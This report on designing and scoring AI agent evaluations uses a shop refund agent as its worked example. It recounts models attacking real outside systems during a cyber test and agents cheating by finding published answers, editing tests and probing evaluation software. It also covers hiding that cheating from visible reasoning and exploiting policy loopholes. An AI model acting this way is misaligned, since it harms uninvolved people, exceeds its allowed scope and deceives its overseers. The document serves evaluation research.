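AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges, which were the only evaluations it ran without them. Staff will have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and it will check that the intended route to a solution works. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. He found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the unrestricted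 access and the missing filters.

A list of approved sites like CAISI's would have let agents download tools, which was AISI's stated purpose. It might not have stopped every unsanctioned action, because a site that supplies software may also let visitors post messages and submit code. A team that wants to allow only downloads has to block posting and code submission too.

### Should the standard list every prohibition?

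CAISI's advice implies that agents should be given written rules, at least for every prohibition that a grader will enforce. All models then have the same information, and graders have something definite to apply. It also seems unfair to fail an agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it.

The developers' own documents ask agents to do more than follow a list of rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects an agent with incomplete instructions to fill in the details itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of wisdom, and so aims to give the model good values, knowledge and wisdom. It asks all current Claude models to avoid actions that are "inappropriate, dangerous, or harmful", whether or not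 an operator has banned them. The practical argument for this approach is that no list can anticipate everything. An employer doesn't tell a new employee not to impersonate strangers, but wouldn't accept the lack of a rule as an excuse from one who did so.

The incident gives the first side a strong argument. AISI left ordinary limits unstated, and models from both companies exceeded them. A short ban on contacting anyone outside the test would have been easy to add and would have removed any doubt about whether the conduct was a breach.

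But there is good evidence that a ban might not have been enough. The faulty prompts explicitly prohibited a route, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack it in 7 of the 10 runs with those prompts. (These are not the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions on the internet.) This was an unusually hard test of obedience because the ban also blocked the intended solution, so an agent might follow a sensible ban more often.

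Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in simulation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. In some trials, the researchers edited the summary of earlier events given to the model so that it described the target as a real person unconnected with the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The result shows that better information alone was not enough, but it doesn't show that an explicit ban would have failed, because the edit added a fact and not a prohibition.

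Models differed greatly under the same conditions, which gives some support to the idea that they can infer ordinary limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44, although some of those five may have lacked the skill to try. Anthropic also replayed the most serious run from a point before the attack on the software project. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

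Newer models did better in both organisations' experiments. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved cautiously because they recognised a test. If so, good conduct in a test would be weak evidence of good conduct with real customers. The conditions of the incident were also very different from those in a shop. After similar incidents in other cyber tests, Anthropic argued that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

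On this evidence, a team should list the prohibitions it can foresee but shouldn't rely on the list to contain the agent. AISI concludes that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". The developers' documents are a useful source of rules, but a phrase such as "avoid inappropriate actions" is too vague to be a criterion, because two experts could easily reach different verdicts.

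A team may still want to know whether its agent respects unstated limits, since real customers will create situations that the rules don't cover. It can test this by leaving a rule out of the prompt but keeping it in the graders' instructions. It should run these tests in a contained environment and report the results separately, because they measure the agent's judgment, while the other runs measure how well it works under stated rules.

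### A scope statement for the refund agent

The shop's policy covers little beyond the payment, so the team has to make several decisions before it can write a full statement. One is whether the agent may open an order before it has verified the customer. The shop allows this because looking at an order changes nothing, but it forbids the agent to reveal anything in the order until the check succeeds. Otherwise, an impostor could learn a customer's address without asking for any money.

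| Part of the scope | What the agent may or must do | How the shop checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Use only the identity check, order lookup, refund and handover tools | Code searches the tool calls |
| Data | Open only orders that the customer asks about; reveal no details before the identity check succeeds | Code compares the orders opened with the request; a model grader reads the messages |
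| Payments | Refund only after a successful identity check, and never more than $100 in total on one order | Code checks the order of events and the sums |
| Larger claims | Hand over any claim above $100 without paying part of it | Code checks the refund record and the colleagues' queue |
| Side effects | Change nothing except the refund record and the colleagues' queue | Code compares the database before and after |
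| Questions | Ask the customer if the request could refer to more than one item | A model grader reads the messages on tasks designed to be ambiguous |
| Failed identity check | Pay nothing, reveal nothing and hand over | Code checks the records; a model grader reads the messages |
| Failed payment | Do not retry; hand over and tell the customer that the refund is not confirmed | Code checks the calls and the queue; a model grader reads the closing message |
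| Honesty | Tell customers and colleagues nothing false about the request or the refund | A model grader compares the messages with the tool results |

The agent is banned from retrying a payment because an error message doesn't always mean that the payment failed. If the first payment went through and only the confirmation was lost, a second attempt would pay the customer twice. Under the same rule, the agent in the false-claim run could have passed by handing the case over and telling the customer the truth.

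The statement contains no rule about tone or the number of turns, because the shop wouldn't fail a run for either. Advice on those subjects can go in the prompt outside the block of rules. The payment rule should stay in the statement even if the shop changes the refund tool to block unverified payments. A blocked attempt would show that the agent had tried to break the rule, and the shop would want to know that before giving the agent a tool without the block.

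## How is a run scored when it succeeds by a route nobody intended?

A capable agent may find a gap in a written policy that its writers didn't notice. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, found two such gaps in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, according to its system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests and risks). The airline's policy didn't let customers modify basic economy bookings, so the designers expected the agent to refuse anyone who asked to change such a flight. But the policy also let every customer change cabin, and customers in higher cabins change flights. In some runs, the agent upgraded the customer and then changed the flight. In others, it cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification". These runs failed because the grading rubric required an outright refusal.

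There is a good case for that verdict. The rule exists so that a cheap ticket doesn't come with the right to change flights. The agent could also move the customer back to basic economy afterwards, leaving them with exactly the changed booking the airline had ruled out. If the agent did this for everyone who asked, the rule would have no effect. Anthropic thinks empathy drove the behaviour, since the model's reasoning included the remark "This is heartbreaking" about a bereaved customer. That is a likeable motive, but an agent that looks for gaps in the rules when it hears a sad story will also do so for a customer who has made the story up.

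The case for passing the runs is that the written policy allowed every step. In the upgrade route, the customer paid the difference in fare and the agent deceived nobody. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls this route "legitimate", and the company's guide to agent evals says the agent found a better solution for the user. An experienced human agent might have suggested the same thing. Anthropic sells the model and so has a reason to present the result favorably, but its system card is more critical and describes a gap between following the letter of instructions and following their spirit.

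Neither verdict is a reliable judgment of the agent, because two experts could read this policy and disagree. The airline has to decide what it wants and state it in the policy. When Anthropic reworded the policy to state that it was meant to prevent modifications by any route, the agent stopped using the gaps. Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline tasks, which changed the scores substantially.

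| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same, and Opus 4.1 scored well below them. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 led by about 10 points, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 scored about the same. The corrections also fixed unrelated errors in the tasks and their grading, so the policy gaps explain only part of the change. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

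The shop's scope statement already closes a similar loophole by limiting the total refund on an order, so the agent can't settle the $140 coffee-machine claim with two payments of $70.

### What counts as cheating?

The airline's gaps lowered the agent's score. Evaluators worry more about unintended routes that raise it, which they call cheating. AISI, CAISI and the non-profit METR (2026), which all test frontier models, each define the term differently.

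| Evaluator | What counts as cheating |
|---|---|
| METR | Improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows |
| AISI | Taking an action that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden, in order to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit |
| CAISI | Solving the task in a way that violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not a rule forbade it |

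The differences matter when the instructions are incomplete. Suppose an agent finds a published answer online and its instructions don't forbid looking. CAISI would call this cheating. METR probably would too, because it expects the model to solve the task "within the expected evaluation constraints". Under the definition in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, whether this is cheating depends on whether the task's scope excludes such searches.

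The airline runs are harder to classify. They don't fit METR's definition, because they made the result worse. They breach the evaluator's intent, as CAISI's definition requires, but they couldn't have inflated a score. Applying AISI's definition reopens the dispute about the policy, because someone has to decide whether the route was in scope.

None of these definitions requires an intent to deceive. CAISI goes furthest, explaining in a late 2025 NIST post that it doesn't try to determine whether a model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was unwelcome.

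### Why the model's understanding can be irrelevant

CAISI's approach makes sense for measuring capability, because people use capability scores to predict what a model could do elsewhere. If an agent passes a hacking test by finding the answer in a published walkthrough, the pass is poor evidence that it could break into a system nobody has written about. The evidence is equally poor whether the agent knew the walkthrough was off limits or thought that looking for it was good research. CAISI adds that loopholes make comparisons between models unfair. Loopholes can also have a large effect on scores. When Scale AI, another evaluator, blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

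Judging conduct is different, because an agent can't obey an intention it had no way of knowing. CAISI once accidentally left the answer to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file, and agents found it. Their passes weren't evidence of hacking skill, but an agent that read a file it was allowed to open may have done nothing wrong. CAISI treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue that is important for real-world use.

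In CAISI's evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, agents sometimes edited the tests meant to check their code. The scoring system restored the original tests before grading, so the edits didn't affect the score. An evaluator interested only in capability could ignore them, but an employer couldn't, because an agent that did this at work might make broken software look correct.

A team judging conduct should therefore ask what it told the agent, what a sensible person would have inferred from those instructions, and what the agent tried to do. Whether the attempt worked matters much less. This is why the shop's scope statement counts an attempted refund as a breach even when it is blocked.

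An agent's own account is weak evidence of what it understood. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they didn't consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was permitted, which may have been a misunderstanding. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no visible reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's visible reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Those cases are strong evidence of bad conduct, but a definition that required such reasoning would miss many of the others.

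### How often do agents cheat?

CAISI used a language model to search the logs of its past agent tests for two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent gets information about the answer that it wouldn't have in the real situation. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task. People then confirmed each case of successful cheating.

| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Successful cases found |
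|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Finding a published solution | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Consulting a later, corrected version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Passing the tests without a real fix | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks) | Causing the required effect without using the intended flaw | Several cases, across Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o |

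These counts can't be compared as rates because CAISI had collected the logs for other purposes, so the models differed between benchmarks and the number of runs also varied on Cybench and CVE-Bench. Its search may also have missed some cases. On SWE-bench Verified, where each model attempted each task once, o4-mini's five cases amount to 1% of the tasks, which would barely change its score. Each case could affect a CVE-Bench score more, because the benchmark has only 15 tasks, each worth almost 7 percentage points. Several models found unintended solutions to the same few tasks, which suggests that those tasks were faulty. If only one model had cheated, and on many different tasks, the model would be the more likely cause.

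Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model CAISI examined tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none of the guesses worked. These models are now old, but the gap between attempted and successful cheating matters for interpreting any cheating rate.

AISI's study, published in July 2026, counted attempts to cheat. It tested five newer models on cyber tasks in which the agent has to find a hidden string within stated limits. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. The Decoder gives the count for GPT-5.4, and the other counts below are calculated from the published rates.

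| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Number of runs out of 475 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | about 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | about 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | about 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | about 37 |

The agents commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder reports that the OpenAI models mostly searched online or attacked other systems, while the Claude models more often got around the restrictions of their test environment. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task and made it unsolvable. The agent tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. This set off a security alert, but AISI found no damage.

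AISI used a language model as a monitor to label the runs. The monitor read each trajectory, including the reasoning where AISI had access to it, and labelled both the whole run and the individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had identified. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI describes its rates as lower bounds.

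That description assumes that few false alarms remain. If a share p of the flagged runs involve cheating, and the monitor catches a share r of all cheating runs, the true rate is the observed rate × p/r. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.95 and r is 0.80. GPT-5.4's true rate would then be 16.7%, above the observed 14.1%. But if p were 0.75 and r were 0.90, the true rate would be 11.8%, and the observed rate would be too high.

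The rates also don't show how many passes were false. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results and says that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results. An agent could try to cheat in 14% of its runs and still have an accurate capability score if reviewers caught every attempt that succeeded.

AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of a model's training substantially influence cheating. But AISI tested only five models from two companies, which is too few to rule out a link. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, whose work NIST summarises, found that more capable models generally cheated more. Their tasks were deliberately impossible, so an agent could pass only by cheating, whereas AISI's tasks were normally solvable.

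More recent figures vary even more. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a start-up that tested models in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the evaluation at a rate of 0.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, but Grok 4.7 did so at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Gray Swan's scenarios and definition differ from AISI's, so the gap between 12.6% and 0.8% doesn't measure how much OpenAI's models have improved. The results do show that capable models don't inevitably cheat at high rates. METR warns, however, that if future models appeared to misbehave much less, they might have learned to avoid detection.

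### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the agent should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, not that the agent itself works for two hours.

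To calculate a horizon, METR times people on a set of software tasks and has the agent attempt the same tasks, usually about eight times each, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − β ln t)),

where p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and α and β are chosen to fit the results. The chance is 50% when ln t = α/β, so the horizon is e^(α/β). If an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the curve doesn't fall to 50% within the range of the tasks. The horizon then has to be extrapolated, and small changes in the results can move it a long way.

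METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, the model obtained information about a task's hidden tests, and in another task it found hidden material that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules for scoring such runs.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
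|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. A reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was unremarkable or far ahead of every other model.

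The confidence intervals are also unusually wide. In January 2026, METR put its usual margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction, and said it was increasing as models became too capable for the tasks. The upper limit for the 71-hour estimate is 160 times the estimate, or about five and a half years of full-time work. Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

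METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models on software and research tasks. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of the conclusions.

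METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should reduce the need to extrapolate, but evaluators must still decide how to score an agent that cheats.

### What each scoring rule measures

To compare the three rules on a smaller example, suppose the shop runs its agent on ten valid refund requests and checks only whether the right sum reached the customer. The agent verifies identity and pays in five runs, fails to pay in two, and pays without verifying identity in three. Those last three runs pass the check by a forbidden route.

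| Scoring rule for the three unchecked refunds | Pass rate | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 5 of 10 (50%) | How often the agent does the job by a permitted route |
| Drop them | 5 of 7 (71%) | How often the agent succeeds in the runs where it doesn't cheat |
| Count them as successes | 8 of 10 (80%) | How often the customer gets the money by any route |

With n runs, h honest passes and c passes by cheating, the three rates are, from lowest to highest, h/n, h/(n − c) and (h + c)/n. They are equal if c = 0. The first and last differ by c/n, so a team can work out how much the choice of rate matters once it has counted the passes that involved cheating.

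Dropping runs can change which tasks the score represents. Suppose six of the requests were simple and four were difficult, and all three unchecked refunds came from the difficult ones. Once the shop drops those three runs, it has six simple runs and one difficult run, so the 71% is mostly a pass rate for simple requests. This problem was more severe for METR, because some of its long tasks had no runs left.

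When the aim is to measure capability, counting cheating as failure can underestimate the agent's skill, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly, while counting cheating as success usually overestimates it. If the shop wants to know how often the agent would have succeeded without the shortcut, the answer is between 50%, if all three cheating runs would have failed, and 80%, if all three would have passed.

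Evaluators can narrow that range by closing the gap and repeating the affected runs. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. It flagged 11 problems that a multi-agent version of the system had solved in unintended ways, blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The system still solved eight of the 11, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as failures would have lowered the score nearly four times as much. Anthropic had used that stricter rule for Claude Opus 4.5 on another test, Humanity's Last Exam, where it marked correct answers as wrong if reviewers confirmed that the model had found them online.

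Repeating runs takes time, and the agent may find another gap. The new runs also can't replace the original ones as evidence of how the agent behaved. If the shop blocked unverified payments and two of the three repeated runs passed, it would have good evidence that the agent could handle 7 of the 10 requests, but it would still know that the agent had paid three people without checking who they were.

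For its release decision, the shop should count unchecked refunds as failures, because it wants to know how the agent will behave with the tools and rules it will have once deployed. An unintended route should count as a failure only if it breaks a stated rule. If the agent finds a permitted solution that the designers hadn't thought of, the run should pass. If the agent finds a gap in the policy, the person responsible for refunds should decide whether to allow the route, and the team should then rewrite the rule and test the agent again.

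## How do teams check that their criteria separate good runs from bad ones?

After the shop settles its rules, it still has to check whether its graders apply them correctly. A query might read the wrong column, a model grader might rely on a false closing message, or a task might refer to an order that doesn't exist. The pass rate would then reflect a fault in the test rather than in the agent. Before a team relies on its criteria, it should try them on runs whose correct verdict it already knows.

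### Two conditions for a meaningful pass

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a sound agent test. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task should measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if, and only if, the agent completed the task. Together they form a chain:

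agent has the ability ⇔ agent completes the task ⇔ grader passes the run

The literal definition of task validity is too strict, because a capable agent sometimes fails by chance. In practice, the task shouldn't contain a shortcut that lets an incapable agent succeed or an obstacle that no capable agent could overcome. Each link can fail in both directions, as these possible faults in the shop's tests illustrate.

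| Condition broken | Wrongly favourable to the agent | Wrongly unfavourable to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | The test version of the identity tool accepts any details, so the agent needn't ask for the right ones | The customer's order is missing from the test database |
| Outcome validity | The grader searches the closing message for "refund has been issued" and passes the false claim | The grader expects "$60.00" and rejects "$60" |

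Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its task checks include whether the tools work, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether each run starts from a clean environment. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the history left over from earlier attempts.

The checks on outcomes depend on the grader. If it compares end states, the checks include accepting every valid end state and looking for changes that the agent had no reason to make, both of which the shop already does. The target state should also be complex enough that a trivial action can't produce it.

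### What audits of existing benchmarks found

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The researchers then measured how much some of these flaws could distort scores.

| Benchmark | Fault | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
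| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests that check its code | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | Scores 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena | The graders accept some empty answers and answers padded with irrelevant material | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome) | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 percentage points too low |

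The first two results are scores an agent could get by exploiting the fault. They don't measure how much ordinary agents gained from it, but they still make the benchmark's scores hard to interpret. On the airline tasks, the do-nothing agent beat a GPT-4o agent, which had scored 35%.

CVE-Bench, the benchmark of attacks on known software flaws, had a subtler fault. In one kind of attack, the attacker tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is correct, then measures the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, but a command can appear there without the database executing it. This fault inflated scores by 32.5%. A grader that passes the false claim because it counts calls to the refund tool as refunds has the same fault.

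Audits of newer programming benchmarks have found faults on a similar scale. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that people had already reviewed. OpenAI audited 138 of them that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. Useful Machines' *SWE-bench Verified benchmark ceiling* reports that OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these, including tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems in training.

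OpenAI chose these problems because a model had struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it still amounts to about 82 problems, which means at least 16% of the full set is affected. If no honest solution could pass any of those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so flaws in the test may explain some of the apparent slowdown in progress.

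OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement because many tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names the original programmers chose, which an agent could only guess or remember. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because a misleading task can be broken but still solvable.

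Tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the automatic tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

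LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* explains that METR mixed in human-written changes known to be good because maintainers can be inconsistent. The result of about one half holds after METR adjusts for this inconsistency. METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, couldn't revise their work after feedback. The same test may measure reasonably well whether code fixes a bug but poorly whether a project would accept it, so a team has to decide what a pass should mean before it can check whether the grader is right.

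A benchmark's validity also depends on whether agents can find shortcuts. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. For each run, a model checked whether the test had exposed a shortcut, whether the agent had used it, and whether the grader had given credit for the result. Reading a hidden file didn't count as using a shortcut if the agent did nothing with the contents.

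On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, 331 of 494 passing runs (67%) had misleading scores, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. The figure was also 67% on AutoLab (24 of 36 runs), but 22% or less on every other benchmark. Some of those lower figures aren't general rates, because the researchers had selected runs that looked suspicious.

To measure the distortion, Shao and colleagues subtract the score that an agent gets without the shortcut from the score it gets with it:

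G = S_exploit − S_intended

In the five cases with a suitable comparison, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These cases show how large the distortion can be but not how large it usually is.

### Does a correct solution pass?

A reference solution is one the team knows is correct. If it fails, either the task is impossible or the grader is wrong. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task, and says that if a frontier model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is probably broken. One task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, asked for a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail.

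The largest correction Anthropic reports was on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that couldn't be reproduced exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the agent less restrictive scaffolding, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't report the effects of the two changes separately, so the fixes alone may not account for all 53 points.

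Some of METR's time-horizon tasks rewarded agents for ignoring instructions. The instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it, so an agent that stopped at the target failed while one that kept improving its result could pass. A reference solution that stopped exactly at the target would have exposed this fault.

For the kettle task, the shop could write a short script that verifies the customer, looks up the order, issues $60 and reports the refund truthfully. It should also write a version that looks up the order before verifying the customer. If only one of them passes, the grader is enforcing a sequence that the policy doesn't require.

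### Does a useless agent fail?

One check is to run an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task, including those where the right response is to refuse. The airline tasks in τ-bench failed this check because their graders verified only that the database hadn't changed. On another benchmark, WildClawBench, Shao and colleagues found an empty submission that received full marks.

The shop's coffee-machine task requires an open case in a colleague's queue, so an agent that does nothing fails it. An agent that hands over every request would pass, and for this task that result is correct. The test set would be at fault if it had too few small claims, which this agent would fail by handing them over.

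Anthropic tested whether Claude searched the web at the right times by including both questions that required a search and questions that Claude could answer from memory. Testing only the first kind could have produced a model that searched for almost everything.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds this balance into pairs of tasks. The agents it tests analyse industrial data and have to stop or change course if an intermediate check fails, for instance because a measuring instrument is unreliable. For each of 40 decision points, the benchmark has one version of the data where the agent should continue and another where it should stop. An agent that always stops gets one task in each pair wrong. The shop could make such a pair by changing only the coffee machine's price from $140 to $60.

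Every reference solution in DMAIC-Bench scores 1.000, and a do-nothing agent scores 0.000. Peng and colleagues point out that these results can't reveal a rule that the designers misunderstood and built into both the reference solutions and the scorer. If the shop's engineer wrongly believed that the limit was $100 per item, the engineer's script would still pass the engineer's grader, so someone else has to check the verdicts.

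### Do experts reach the same verdict?

Two experts working independently can show whether the wording of one task is clear. For a larger set of runs, a team also needs a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Fleiss' kappa (κ) is a common choice when three or more people give verdicts:

κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P̄ is the share of reviewer pairs who agree on a run, averaged over all runs. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the reviewers gave verdicts at random but kept the same overall rates of passes and fails. If p is the share of all verdicts that are passes, Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)². κ is 1 when the reviewers agree on every run and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

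Suppose three people review ten refund runs. They agree on eight, passing seven and failing one, and vote two to one to pass each of the other two. Only one of the three pairs of reviewers agrees in a two-to-one vote, so the average agreement between pairs is P̄ = (8 + 2 × ⅓)/10 = 0.87. Passes make up 25 of the 30 verdicts, so the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = 0.72, and κ = 0.52.

Suppose instead that they all pass four runs, all fail four, and split on two more, once in each direction. P̄ is still 0.87, but Pₑ falls to 0.50 and κ rises to 0.73. When nearly every run is good, reviewers can agree most of the time without showing that they can recognise a bad one, so a team that wants to measure agreement should include plenty of bad runs.

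Peng and colleagues asked three certified quality-engineering experts to review 60 decisions from DMAIC-Bench independently and blind.

| Question | κ | Decisions on which all three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Should the agent have continued or stopped? | 0.76 | 51 of 60 |
| Does the report assert a forbidden conclusion? | 0.72 | 44 of 60 |
| Is the report complete? | 0.69 | 55 of 60 |
| Is the agent's conduct acceptable overall? | 0.68 | 45 of 60 |
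| Did the agent make extra computations? | 0.65 | 39 of 60 |
| Does the report recommend a forbidden action? | 0.56 | 41 of 60 |

The experts were unanimous most often on whether the report was complete, but that question has only the third-highest κ, probably because nearly every report was complete. Forbidden recommendations have the lowest κ, so a team using that criterion should clarify it before asking a model to apply it.

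The majority view of three experts matched the benchmark's label on 39 of the 40 decisions where the agent should have stopped, and on 16 of the 20 where it should have continued. In one disputed case, a measurement check required a score of at least 5 and the instrument scored 4.82. Two experts thought the margin too small to rule out the next step. Peng and colleagues kept the label because they had finalized the scoring before the review. They had used an earlier review of 30 decisions to improve the scorer, so the later review was a fair test of it. They warn that agreement doesn't prove a verdict right, since all three experts can make the same mistake.

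The choice of criterion can change the result even when experts agree on what happened. Peng and colleagues rescored the same 60 decisions in three ways.

| Criterion | Correct when the agent should stop | Correct when it should continue |
|---|---|---|
| Any forbidden computation is an error | 17% | 90% |
| The same, but forgiving the agent if experts accepted how it handled the result | 55% | 100% |
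| Experts judge whether the decision was correct | 50% | 75% |

Under the strict criterion, the agents rarely stopped when they should have. Under the other two, they got these decisions right about half the time, because many had made a forbidden computation but not relied on it in their reports. If a factory's staff act only on the final report, the experts' criterion is closer to the harm they want to prevent. The strict criterion makes more sense when the computation itself does harm, for example by using private data without permission.

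### What does reading trajectories add?

Reference solutions and expert labels mostly test for faults a team has already thought of. Reading trajectories can reveal others. Anthropic doesn't accept a score until someone has studied the test and read some of the trajectories. Whoever reads a failed run should check whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected valid work.

A research update from the UK AI Security Institute shows how much a pass rate can leave out. Its staff examined 6,390 trajectories from nine models that each attempted 71 cyber tasks ten times. They read a sample of failed runs from ten of the tasks, then compared all the trajectories by length and tool use. Finally, they searched for particular features using keywords and a language model.

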